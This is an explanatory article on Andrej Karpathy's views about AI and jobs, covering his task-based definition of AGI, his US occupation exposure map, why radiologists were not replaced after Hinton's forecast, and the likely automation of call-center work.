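# Andrej Karpathy on AI and jobs: radiologists, call centers and gradual automation

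## Karpathy's statements on work, and what he means by jobs, tasks and exposure

Andrej Karpathy is an AI researcher and one of the field's best-known teachers. He earned his doctorate at Stanford, joined the founding team of OpenAI in 2015, and was director of AI at the carmaker Tesla from 2017 to 2022, where he led the computer-vision team for its Autopilot driving software. He returned to OpenAI in 2023, then left in 2024 and founded Eureka Labs, a company that applies AI to education. On 19 May 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and so sells the automation he describes. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, his job there is to start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pre-training, the huge first stage of training that gives a model its core knowledge. He was still there in July, when he denied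 a rumour that he had quit, according to 杨 (2026), *卡帕西辟谣：我没从Anthropic离职* ("Karpathy denies rumour: I have not left Anthropic"), which also gives the dates of his earlier jobs.

He made nearly all of his main statements about jobs before that move, though, while he was working independently:

- On 25 September 2025 he posted about radiologists, whose profession had kept growing despite a famous prediction of its end.
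- On 17 October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released the interview that holds most of the argument, Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Fortune (2025) covered it three days later.
- On the weekend of 14 and 15 March 2026 he published, and then withdrew, a map of US occupations coloured by their exposure to AI.
- On 20 March 2026 he appeared on the podcast No Priors, an interview that Ma (2026), in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months*, wrote up the next day.
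- On 29 April 2026 the investment firm Sequoia Capital put out a video of his talk on programming with AI agents, which Glasp's *How Does Agentic Engineering Transform AI Development?* (2026) carries as a transcript.

The Decoder noted that Karpathy's opinion of coding agents rose sharply during those months, so his remarks about agents from October 2025 may no longer reflect his view.

Since May, Karpathy seems to have said little about employment. The closest is a June 2026 comment on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, in which he wrote that his own demand for software was growing as software became easier to get. He named the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper to produce can raise demand so much that total use of the input grows. This is one enthusiast describing his own demand while praising his employer's product, so it is weak evidence about how many programmers companies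 will hire.

### A definition of AGI built on tasks

Patel had asked Karpathy how to chart progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some people use school grades, with models moving from high school to a doctorate. Others use the length of the tasks a model can finish alone. Karpathy disliked the school grades and was tempted to reject the question altogether, because he sees AI as an extension of computing, and there is no agreed way to chart computing's progress since the 1970s.

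He then defined AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at human performance or better, a definition he remembers from OpenAI's early days and has kept ever since. This is a very high bar because it covers lifting boxes and fixing pipes as well as writing reports. Karpathy objects that people lower it without much comment by excluding physical work from the start and talking only about digital knowledge work. He called this exclusion "a pretty major concession."

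How major this is depends on how much of the economy is knowledge work. Karpathy said he did not know the numbers, but guessed in conversation that 10% to 20% is work someone could do from home. He added that this would still be a market of a few trillion dollars in the US alone. That amount is about right for such a share of an economy of roughly $30 trillion a year, but his own map later suggested a larger share.

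In October 2025, he did not think AI had made a huge dent yet, measured against the full definition. He expected gradual automation of digital work and, some time later, of physical work, with economic growth staying near 2% a year throughout. He had looked for the effects of computers and the iPhone in the GDP figures and could not find them, because each technology spread so slowly that its effect averaged out into the same curve.

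Patel disagreed, arguing that true AGI would be labour itself, as if the world had gained billions of capable people. He added that growth had jumped before, from about 0.2% to 2% in the Industrial Revolution. Karpathy answered that computing was labour too, because computers took over information processing that people used to do. He said many of those jobs disappeared and growth carried on as before. He thought Patel was presupposing a sudden jump to a fully flexible human "in a box", but said he was willing to be convinced either way.

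The disagreement between Karpathy and Patel depends on the form in which AI arrives. Patel's population argument is strong if AI arrives as a complete substitute for a human worker. If it arrives as systems that do some tasks and fail at others, people will need years to fit them into existing work. Steady growth is also compatible with the loss of whole occupations, so Karpathy's GDP forecast doesn't mean that any particular line of work is safe.

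### Why he counts tasks and not jobs

In the interview, Karpathy began to apply the definition by asking which jobs AI can already do, then corrected himself and said that one should think of tasks. He explained that "society will refactor" jobs according to which of their tasks turn out to be automatable. In programming, refactoring means reorganising code into different pieces without changing what it does.

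A task is one piece of work, such as answering a billing question. A job is a set of tasks that one person does, and employers can change the set. Suppose five clerks each spend 40% of their time on data entry, and software takes it over. The software hasn't taken over any clerk's whole job, but the remaining work fills only three posts. The employer might cut two people, or keep all five and give them work that nobody had time for, including checking the software. Knowing which tasks AI can do is not enough to predict which will happen.

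Job titles are therefore a poor gauge of AI's effect on work. A job can keep its title while most of its content changes, and headcount can fall even if AI never masters a whole job. Karpathy gave radiology as an example of a forecast that had gone wrong. Computers became very good at recognising things in images, but the job remained messy and included many other duties.

Anthropic, his current employer, is a recent case of regrouping. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. Output per person rose, and human attention became the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees turned to "meta-work," such as building tools to see what the agents were doing. Hiring managers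 began to put more weight on judgment and autonomy and less on technical expertise.

That is close to what Karpathy described, with new tasks forming around the automated ones. But Wilmers and colleagues also found that junior technical positions made up a smaller share of the company's hiring, so the regrouped jobs may suit experienced people better than beginners. Anthropic is also a single company reporting on itself, and it has more reason than almost any other to organise its work around AI.

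### The map of 342 occupations

In March 2026 Karpathy quantified the idea in his *US Job Market Visualizer*. It covers 342 occupations, totalling 143 million jobs, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' Occupational Outlook Handbook. Each occupation is a rectangle whose area is proportional to its employment. Users can colour the rectangles by projected growth, median pay, required education or "Digital AI Exposure."

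Exposure means how much AI could reshape an occupation, not how many of its jobs will be lost. To score each occupation, Karpathy's code downloads its Handbook page and sends the description to a language model, Google's Gemini Flash, with a fixed prompt. The model returns a number from 0 to 10 and a reason of two or three sentences, and nobody observed workers or timed their tasks as part of the scoring.

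In the prompt Karpathy asks the model to weigh direct effects, where AI does tasks that people do now, and indirect ones, where AI makes each worker so productive that employers need fewer. He then adds a shortcut. If a person could do the job entirely from a home office on a computer, exposure is "inherently high" and the score should be 7 or more, even where today's AI cannot handle every part of it. He also supplies anchors:

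| Score | Kind of work | Examples in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–1 | Almost entirely physical, in unpredictable places | Roofer, landscaper, commercial diver |
| 2–3 | Mostly physical or interpersonal; AI helps at the edges | Electrician, plumber, firefighter |
| 4–5 | A mix of knowledge work and physical presence | Registered nurse, police officer, veterinarian |
| 6–7 | Mainly knowledge work, with some need for judgment or presence | Teacher, manager, accountant |
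| 8–9 | Almost entirely on a computer | Software developer, translator, paralegal |
| 10 | Routine digital information processing | Data entry clerk, telemarketer |

Software developers scored 9, roofers 1 and medical transcriptionists 10. The first two scores were unsurprising, since the prompt had already listed those occupations in the same bands. But the model did not always follow the prompt's examples. It gave accountants an 8, above the band where Karpathy had placed them.

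Published summaries of the map differ, partly because some are based on counts of occupations and others on counts of jobs. The average score is 5.3 if each of the 342 occupations counts equally, but 4.9 if each is weighted by its number of jobs, because large occupations tend to have lower scores. Ma (2026) gives the weighted average in *An OpenAI cofounder 'vibe coded' an analysis* and also reports averages of 6.7 for occupations paying over $100,000 a year and 3.4 for those paying under $35,000.

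*Which Jobs are at Risk From AI?*, from the Indian policy institute CSEP, reports that 38.1% of occupations and 34.3% of employment, or about 49 million jobs, score 7 or more. *Karpathy Releases Interactive AI Job Exposure Map Scoring 342 U.S. Occupations*, an early Noqta write-up credited to an "AI Bot," puts the figure at 42% of jobs, or about 60 million. The two employment figures cannot both be right for the same set of scores. Noqta also presents 5.3 as the average across all US jobs, when it is the average across occupations, so CSEP's count is safer to use.

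Karpathy's October guess of 10% to 20% looks low even against CSEP's figure of a third of employment, though the two do not measure quite the same thing. Every home-office job should score at least 7, but an occupation that involves some physical presence can also score 7, so a third is closer to an upper limit on remote-capable work than an estimate of it. However, high-scoring occupations tend to pay more, so their share of wages is probably larger than their share of jobs.

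### How the map became a forecast, and what the score leaves out

Many people online took the map as a prediction of doom for office workers. Noqta described the scale as running from no risk to "fully replaceable." A blog post of 15 March, *Andrej Karpathy's AI job displacement scoring project covering 342 BLS occupations*, relabelled the scores as displacement risk. Karpathy took the map down that Sunday. He said it was a two-hour Saturday project, "vibe coded" (made by telling an AI what to build), and that people had "wildly misinterpreted" it despite the documentation. He did not answer Ma's questions about the right interpretation.

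The project's documentation had done little to prevent misreading. The GitHub user dnet5 kept a copy of the project, *AI Exposure of the US Job Market*, with an earlier description. Karpathy introduced the map there as an analysis of "how susceptible" each occupation is to AI and automation, with colours from green for safe to red for exposed. The description defined exposure as reshaping but did not warn against reading the scores as job losses.

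When Karpathy restored the map, he gave it a more neutral title, made exposure one of four colour layers and added the missing warnings. In the new description on GitHub, *US Job Market Visualizer*, he writes that a high score does not predict that a job will disappear, and that the scores are rough estimates by a language model. They do not account for how demand responds to lower prices, demand from customers who cannot yet afford to buy, regulatory barriers, or people's preference for human workers.

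Demand alone can determine whether jobs are lost or gained. Suppose AI doubles what each software developer produces. If customers then want 20% more software, employers need only 60% as many developers. If customers want three times as much, employers need 50% more developers. A score of 9 is consistent with either outcome. According to tmfnk.pages.dev's summary of *No Priors*, Karpathy leaned cautiously towards the hopeful case for software, noting that banks opened more branches after cash machines were introduced.

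Karpathy's prompt leans toward job losses, which helps explain why readers saw them in the map. He asked the model to count the productivity gains that reduce the need for workers, but not the extra demand that might restore it. He also asked it to allow for the steep improvement of AI, although he describes the layer as an estimate of what current AI will do. The scores therefore combine AI's current abilities with a forecast of its progress.

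Despite its objections, CSEP finds that the ranking broadly agrees with formal research on exposure, which also puts writing, coding and analysis near the top and manual work near the bottom. That agreement is weak confirmation, because Karpathy built the same division into the prompt and, as CSEP notes, language models tend to repeat familiar narratives when asked for such judgments. CSEP adds that exposure may show where AI will first affect the flow of work, but not whether AI will replace workers, assist them or create new demand for what they make.

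CSEP's other main objection is that a single score per occupation hides the differences between its tasks. This flaw is awkward for Karpathy, who insists on counting tasks. The first version of the map listed physicians among its examples for a score of 4 to 5. The Handbook treats physicians and surgeons as one occupation, so a radiologist, who works largely from images on a screen, gets the same score as a surgeon.

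## Why radiologists were not replaced

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. They became the usual test case for AI and jobs in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, spoke at a Toronto conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. He said that people "should stop training radiologists now" and that it was "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the technique behind modern image recognition, would do better than radiologists. In the fuller quotations from Data Skeptic and The New Republic, he immediately added that it might be ten years, which moves his deadline from 2021 to 2026. Several later accounts, including The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, leave out the ten-year figure.

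The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton had the expertise to predict that AI would take over diagnosis from images. But his advice to stop training radiologists also depended on what else they do, how regulators would respond and how many scans doctors would order, and he was no authority on those.

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He described AI as making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient" and more accurate, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. At a separate event he said he had underestimated the timeline by about a factor of three,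 according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* Tripling his original five-year estimate moves the date to about 2031.

### Ten years of employment and pay

In *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the economist Christoph Herpfer says the number of active US radiologists grew by about 10% over the decade. Employers had 7,469 open job postings in May 2026, a fifth of them open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year.

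These figures contradict the forecast, but they don't amount to a hiring boom. Growth of 10% in ten years is roughly the pace of overall US payroll employment. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55%, to 400, so this much-cited hospital is not representative of the country. Some shortage figures are for a different occupation. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is about 600 people short, but those are the technologists who operate the scanners.

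### Karpathy's four reasons

On 25 September 2025 Karpathy recommended Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, an article by the researcher Deena Mousa, and summarised why the forecast had failed. Blockchain.News' *Karpathy* (2025), a market-news item that paraphrases his post, gives four reasons:

1. Benchmarks, the standardised tests of AI performance, are too narrow to capture real cases.
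2. The job has many sides besides image recognition.
3. Regulation, insurance, liability and institutional inertia slow deployment.
4. By the Jevons paradox, faster radiologists attract more demand for scans.

All four follow Mousa's article closely, so her evidence is the basis of his argument and not a second opinion that confirms it.

In the October interview with Patel, Karpathy also said radiology was "not a good example" and that he did not know why Hinton had picked such a messy, complicated profession. He would have looked first at jobs made of short, rote, self-contained tasks.

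### Benchmarks and hospitals

In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But this was one task on one kind of image, and most radiology software is still that narrow. To cover even a modest part of a day's work, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models and know which task each one is for.

Mousa counted more than 700 radiology models cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* gives a more recent count of 1,041, out of 1,357 AI medical devices of all kinds. The models cover less of radiologists' work than their number suggests. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models in Mousa's article but only a minority of the scans Americans have.

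A model's performance can also drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a new hospital, which may use different equipment or record its data differently. Of the 2024 models with a reported number of test sites, 38% were tested at a single hospital. Developers also tend to train models on clear images with an agreed diagnosis, leaving out the blurry and ambiguous ones that doctors find hard. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

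Mammography software shows how misleading laboratory results can be. The FDA approved an early kind of computer-aided detection in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid radiologists an extra $7 per screening mammogram for using it. By 2010 they were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. But an analysis of 430,000 mammograms from 43 community clinics between 1998 and 2002 had already found that doctors at the seven clinics that adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer.

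Part of the problem was how people used the software. In a 2004 trial, specialists who saw the computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group reading the same films without prompts found 68%. Many of those using the software seemed to assume that a film with no prompt was clean. Radiologists are still learning when to trust software and when to overrule it, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs*.

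Current AI did much better in a large Swedish trial of breast screening, whose full results Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in Sweden. In the other group, AI first scored each mammogram for risk, and a second radiologist read only those with the highest scores. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, although that difference was not statistically significant.

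The trial weakens Karpathy's first reason, at least for breast screening, because the AI worked in ordinary clinics on ordinary patients. But the trial concerned one well-defined question that developers have studied for decades, and at least one radiologist still read every image.

### The rest of the job

Mousa's main evidence that radiology is more than reading scans is a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals. They spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest overseeing examinations, discussing results with other doctors, teaching, and checking which scans colleagues had ordered. Mousa suggests that if software speeds up reading, radiologists may spend more time on these other tasks, and Herpfer argues the same.

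A reader's comment under Mousa's article points out that 36% is probably too low for the kind of radiologist people have in mind. The study counted meals and personal time as part of the day. It also included teaching and interventional radiology (image-guided procedures), and many radiologists do neither. Talking to colleagues took only about 18% of the time. The study also predates the recent rise in caseloads.

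Individual radiologists also differ widely from the average. Jeff Chang, a co-founder of Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. That leaves little time for anything else, so an AI that could read reliably would threaten his old job far more than that of a radiologist who performs procedures. Chang's own software has a much narrower task, drafting the conclusions of reports, and saves close to an hour per shift.

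In their book *Prediction Machines*, written before Mousa's work, Gans and his co-authors listed tasks that would remain for people. These included choosing which image to take, interpreting the machine's output and overruling it when the doctor had information it lacked. They left open whether radiologists would keep these tasks, because other specialists might take them over or hospitals might combine radiology with pathology in a new job.

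### Rules, insurers and inertia

The FDA requires more proof for software that works alone than for software that assists a doctor. Makers of an assistive tool need only show that it matches products already on the market. Makers of an autonomous tool must also prove that it will reject any scan it cannot handle, such as a blurry one or one from an unfamiliar machine. IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, is one of the few autonomous tools to have passed. It can be used only on adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and it must stop and refer the patient to a specialist if the picture is poor. A company that retrains an approved model must get it approved again.

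Payment rules and liability are further barriers. Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician performs the final read. Malpractice insurers worry that one faulty program could harm many patients at once, and some don't cover diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed. The insurer Berkley has a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion." The maker of IDx-DR got round the liability barrier by accepting liability itself when clinics follow the instructions.

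Adoption has been slow even where the law allows it. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of those who had begun to pilot or deploy it reported a high degree of success. In 2026 the share using AI was still roughly half, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*.

People disagree about how much of this delay is due to the limits of the technology. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie, a news site for the imaging profession, published a rebuttal saying that AI was not ready to do so at any meaningful scale. Both have a stake in the question, since Katz's hospitals would save money if he is right and AuntMinnie's readers could lose their jobs. Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI #136*, an issue of his AI newsletter, agrees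 with Katz about where the technology is heading. He replied to Karpathy that only regulation would keep people interpreting images for much longer.

Rules and technical limits are hard to separate, though, because rules partly depend on evidence. Medicare began paying extra for computer-aided mammography when early trials looked good and stopped in 2018, after large clinical studies had found little benefit. If the Swedish results hold up elsewhere, rules could change in AI's favour in the same way. Medicare took 17 years to change course, which suggests that this could be slow.

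### The Jevons paradox and the headcount formula

Karpathy's fourth reason is the only one that predicts more work for radiologists when AI succeeds. Whether it also means more radiologists depends on a simple formula:

headcount = demand ÷ output per worker

A Jevons effect adds jobs only if cheaper or quicker work makes demand grow faster than output per worker.

Mousa cites the switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s as a precedent. At Vancouver General Hospital, the switch raised radiologists' productivity by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. The median wait for reports on X-rays of patients leaving emergency departments fell from 76 hours to 38 after digitisation. Doctors began to order scans they would once have skipped, such as whole-body CT for injured patients. Across the US, imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% from 2000 to 2008, without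 a matching rise in visits to doctors. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs.

Using her figures in the formula, if productivity had risen everywhere as it did in Vancouver, 60% more imaging would have required about 26% more radiologists for plain X-rays (1.60 ÷ 1.27) but 19% fewer for CT (1.60 ÷ 1.98). This is only a rough check, because it applies one Canadian hospital's gains to the whole US and assumes that every type of imaging grew at the same rate, when CT probably grew faster. Still, it shows that even a large rise in demand may not be enough to offset productivity gains.

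Interim results from the Swedish trial showed that current AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Screening would have to grow to about 1.8 times its former volume (1 ÷ 0.56) to keep reading hours level. Faster reading alone is unlikely to cause that growth, because Sweden invites women of set ages at set intervals.

However, most of that saving came from dropping the second reader. In the US one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so the same system would save much less there. Reading is also only part of the job. If a radiologist spends 36% of the day reading, cutting that time by 44% frees about 16% of total working time. A 19% increase in every kind of work would use up the freed time.

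Mowshowitz calculates that if AI fully automated a third of the job, the profession as a whole would need more than 50% more work before it added jobs. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to a journal that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. At that rate, growth of 50% would take roughly 12 years. Rising demand could therefore offset that much automation over a decade or more, but probably not within three or four years, unless cheaper reading of scans made demand grow much faster.

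### Whether AI caused the growth

Caseloads have risen for several reasons unrelated to AI. Americans are getting older, and people over 65 use medical imaging at least twice as much as everyone else, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026). More people have had health insurance since the Affordable Care Act. Emergency and primary care doctors also order scans to protect themselves from lawsuits.

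Quiroz-Gutierrez gives AI some of the credit, because FDA-approved tools have made imaging cheaper and faster. Yet if only half of radiologists use AI, and most early adopters report less than a high degree of success, its effect on national demand has probably been small so far. Since national growth alone can't show a Jevons effect, a convincing test would compare imaging volumes at hospitals that adopted AI with volumes at similar hospitals that did not.

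Pay is just as ambiguous as evidence. Mousa reports that radiologists' average income in 2025 was $520,000, over 48% higher than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third in that time, so the real increase was closer to 10%. Mowshowitz attributes high pay mainly to a shortage of radiologists, made worse by students who avoided the field because they expected AI to take the jobs.

Hinton's warning may therefore have helped to raise radiologists' pay. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette, graduates of US medical schools filled only 41% of radiology residency (training) places in 2020 because students saw the career as too risky. Graduates of foreign schools could take the remaining places, so those places did not all go unfilled. Programmes offered a record 1,208 diagnostic radiology positions in 2025, 4% more than a year earlier, but residency often takes five or six years, so the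 increase will do little to ease the shortage until about 2030.

Patel suggested in the interview that radiologists' pay might rise because they do the last step AI cannot do, but Karpathy didn't think this was happening yet.

### How far the example extends to other jobs

Gans finds the outcome reassuring and compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. A dead canary may have died of something other than gas, but a live one is good evidence that the air is safe. Radiology looked easy for AI to automate, so its survival should make people more confident about other jobs.

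Radiology can show how AI will affect other jobs only if those jobs face similar conditions. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* (2025) argues that radiologists have protections most workers lack. It says that the law prevents customers from hiring someone else, that a competitor who took the legal risk would still have to pay a radiologist, and that anyone who replaced one would probably face a lawsuit. The post examined ten randomly chosen AI radiology products. Patients could not legally buy any of them for their own use, and only one had a billing code that lets a provider charge extra for using it, but only when combined with human labour.

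Ten products are a small sample, and one was for ultrasound technicians. A commenter called titotal also objected that patients were never likely to buy the software, and that the realistic threat is a hospital taking the scans and sending them to an AI company to read. The author replied that the FDA's authorisations restrict who may use the products and that a hospital would be reluctant to risk a malpractice suit. Titotal also argued that some of these uses may be illegal because the products don't yet work well enough, which is harder to answer.

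Karpathy accepts much of this argument, since he considers radiology a bad choice. If the profession was unusually hard to automate, its survival is weak evidence about a typical office job, but it is still evidence against inferring the end of a job from a benchmark score, which is how Karpathy used it. Mousa describes content moderation as a case with fewer barriers. At Facebook, machines make 94% of decisions about which posts to remove or restrict, and at Instagram they make 98%.

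The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan draws a different lesson in a comment that Simon Willison quotes. As far as Narayanan can tell, nobody has identified a task at which human radiologists beat AI, yet the number of radiologists is growing. He suggests that the idea of jobs as "bundles of tasks" may be incomplete. He thinks most people would deny that their own job could be automated by automating a list of its tasks, but find the idea plausible for jobs they know less well.

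Mousa's evidence casts doubt on his premise, since many kinds of scan have few or no AI products and software can't perform a biopsy. But his conclusion, which doesn't depend on that premise, is a problem for Karpathy, who analyzed tasks instead of jobs to make better predictions. A radiologist who signs a report takes responsibility for it. Signing takes seconds and would barely show up in a study of how radiologists spend their time, but hospitals can't bill Medicare without it.

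## Call centers and the kinds of work he expects to change first

No law requires a licensed professional to answer a question about a phone bill, so call-center agents lack the protection that radiologists get from having to sign their reports. Karpathy told Patel that radiology was a poor example and offered call centers as a better one, saying he would expect AI to handle much of the rote work there already. He said he had no "first-level access" to the industry, and he drew partly on his experience as a customer. He guessed that a call takes ten minutes, then remarked that in his experience it took a lot longer.

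### The features on his list

In his September 2025 post on radiologists, as Blockchain.News paraphrases it, Karpathy expected jobs to change sooner if they consist of short, rote, independent, closed and forgiving tasks. In the interview a month later he added that call-center work is purely digital. A worker takes a call, completes a task, changes a few database entries and starts again.

| Feature | Routine call-center work | Radiology |
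| --- | --- | --- |
| Rote: the same steps each time | Yes | Partly; reading common scans is repetitive, but advising other doctors isn't |
| Independent: one task doesn't depend on another | Mostly; each call concerns a different customer | Partly; radiologists often compare a scan with earlier ones |
| Closed: little outside context | Mostly; the agent needs the database and the caller | No; the patient's history and the doctor's question matter |
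| Short | Ten minutes or more, by Karpathy's guess | Often a few minutes for a scan, much longer for a procedure |
| Forgiving: mistakes are cheap to fix | Usually; a second call can correct a wrong entry | No; a missed cancer can kill |
| Digital | Yes | Reading is; procedures and patients are not |

Radiology fits this list better than Karpathy's dismissal of it suggests. If Jeff Chang's night shifts lasted ten hours, his 150 to 200 studies took three or four minutes each, less than Karpathy's estimate for a phone call. Mousa's article in Works in Progress began with the same puzzle, that radiology still needs more people even though it has digital images, clear benchmarks and repeatable tasks. Reading scans clearly differs from answering calls only in how much outside context the work needs and how serious a mistake is.

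The consequences of a mistake depend on the law as well as on the work. A call center that gives a customer the wrong delivery date rarely has to worry about the malpractice suits and wary insurers that slow the adoption of AI in radiology.

The list also leaves out verifiability, meaning how easily a program can check the result of the work. Karpathy writes in his blog post *Verifiability* that in the 1980s the best predictor of computing's effect on a job was whether someone could specify the work as a rote procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. For today's AI, he gives more weight to verifiability. Call center work meets this criterion less well, because software can confirm that an address has changed in the database but can't easily confirm that the company treated the caller fairly.

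### A disputed bill

A customer might call, furious about a $300 roaming charge, after a shop assistant told her that her plan covered the trip. She has already called twice. The work is still digital and may still be short, but it lacks most of the other features. The database doesn't record what the shop assistant promised, so the agent has to decide whether to believe the customer and whether to waive the charge. The answer depends on what two earlier agents told her.

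Mistakes are also more serious here. A refusal may lose the customer or lead to a complaint to the regulator, and software that was too generous could repeat the error across thousands of calls before anyone noticed. Deciding who has the authority to give away the company's money may be harder than handling the customer's anger, since a program can keep producing polite replies for as long as the call lasts.

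Karpathy's list therefore works better for sorting tasks than occupations, which fits his own advice to count tasks. A call-center job is also a bundle of tasks, though a simpler one than a radiologist's. Silicon Continent's *A New Year’s letter to a young person* proposes a useful test for a partly automated job, which is whether the remaining tasks fit together well enough to justify a role. In a call center they probably do, because disputes, complaints and odd cases add up to a harder version of the same job, though for fewer people.

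Some companies already seem to be redesigning the job this way. eSkill's *AI is overtaking contact centers. What’s left for human agents?* cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 85% of customer-service leaders were expanding their human agents' responsibilities as AI reduced the number of contacts.

### The autonomy slider

Karpathy expects companies to automate even call-center work gradually, by moving an "autonomy slider". He had presented this idea in June 2025 in a talk on what he calls Software 3.0, meaning programs that people write as plain-language instructions to a language model. His main example was Cursor, an AI code editor in which a programmer can accept a suggested line, ask for changes to a selected passage, or let an agent work across the whole project. The programmer chooses how much to delegate depending on the difficulty of each task, and checks the results.

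In the October interview, he applied the slider to a whole workforce. AI would handle 80% of the volume and pass the other 20% to people, who would also supervise teams of five AIs doing the more rote work. He expected new companies to build software for managing these imperfect AIs. He also expected similar arrangements to spread across the economy, although he thought many jobs were much harder than call-center work.

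Programmers using Cursor move the slider themselves and keep the time they save, whereas in a call center the employer moves it and the agents have no say in how many calls reach them. The same kind of tool that seems to help programmers can therefore let a call center employer cut payroll.

### What the 80/20 split would do to 100 agents

If a call center has 100 agents, the number of calls stays constant and every call takes equally long, then once AI handles 80% of the calls, the center needs 20 people for the rest. "One AI" here means enough software to do one agent's work.

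The number of people the center needs then depends on who supervises the AIs. If those 20 people also supervise the 80 AIs, four each, the center needs 20. If supervision is a separate job, with one person for every five AIs, the center needs another 16, for a total of 36.

The weakest assumption is that all calls take equally long, because AI will take the easy ones first. If an easy call takes five minutes and a hard one takes 20, and a fifth of the calls are hard, those calls take up half of the agents' time. The center then needs 50 people to answer the hard calls, plus ten to supervise the 50 AIs that answer the easy ones.

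| Assumptions | Answering calls | Separate supervisors | Total | Growth in calls needed to keep 100 jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal calls; the same people supervise | 20 | 0 | 20 | 5 times |
| Equal calls; supervisors are extra | 20 | 16 | 36 | 2.8 times |
| Hard calls take four times as long; supervisors are extra | 50 | 10 | 60 | 1.7 times |

Karpathy seems to have had the first version in mind, since he described the same people taking the difficult calls and running the teams. But it is hard to monitor four conversations while talking to someone about a disputed bill. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention was the bottleneck at Anthropic, where agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Anthropic's agents do longer and more varied tasks than answering calls, so the comparison is loose, but it favours the versions with extra supervisors.

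In all three versions, people stay in charge but the number of jobs falls sharply. "Partial" refers to how much of the work AI does, which is little guide to how many people keep their jobs. Only a large rise in demand, the Jevons effect that helped radiologists, would prevent the cuts.

Demand for customer support may not respond that strongly. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that there really is a fixed "lump of calls" to answer. It estimates that a call costs $2 to $10 when a human handles it and pennies when AI does. People call their bank because they have a problem, and cheaper calls won't create many new problems. Companies do ration support today by making customers wait, and some customers give up. Shorter queues would bring some of them back, but the number of calls would have to nearly triple to save every job in the second version.

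### What happened when agents got an AI assistant

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a much smaller step toward automation. They followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during text chats, and agents could use or ignore them. Different groups got the assistant at different times, so the economists could compare agents who already had it with agents who were still waiting for it.

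Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and less experienced workers gained the most, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Fortune (2026) gives 14%, the figure in an earlier version of the study.

If demand stays constant, a 15% gain means that 87 agents can do the work of 100. That is a much smaller cut than in any version of Karpathy's scenario, because a person still handled every chat. The assistant also ran on a GPT-3-generation model, several years behind current systems, so the result is better evidence about who benefits from such help than about how much today's AI can do. It suggests that an assistant can bring beginners closer to the level of experienced agents. Under the 80/20 split, beginners would lose that advantage because AI would take the simple calls they learn on.

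### The employment record

Karpathy expected call centers to change early, and that has held up so far. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, puts global call-center headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount fell from a year earlier only in the last eight, and the latest fall was the steepest.

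The decline therefore began around the third quarter of 2024, a year before the interview. The change Karpathy described was already under way, though he apparently had not seen the figures.

According to Revelio, call-center employment in middle-income countries moved in step with other office and administrative work before ChatGPT. Afterwards, it stalled or shrank while other white-collar work kept growing. A general slump in office hiring would not produce that gap, but a shift from phone calls to apps and websites might, even without AI. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that AI caused the decline.

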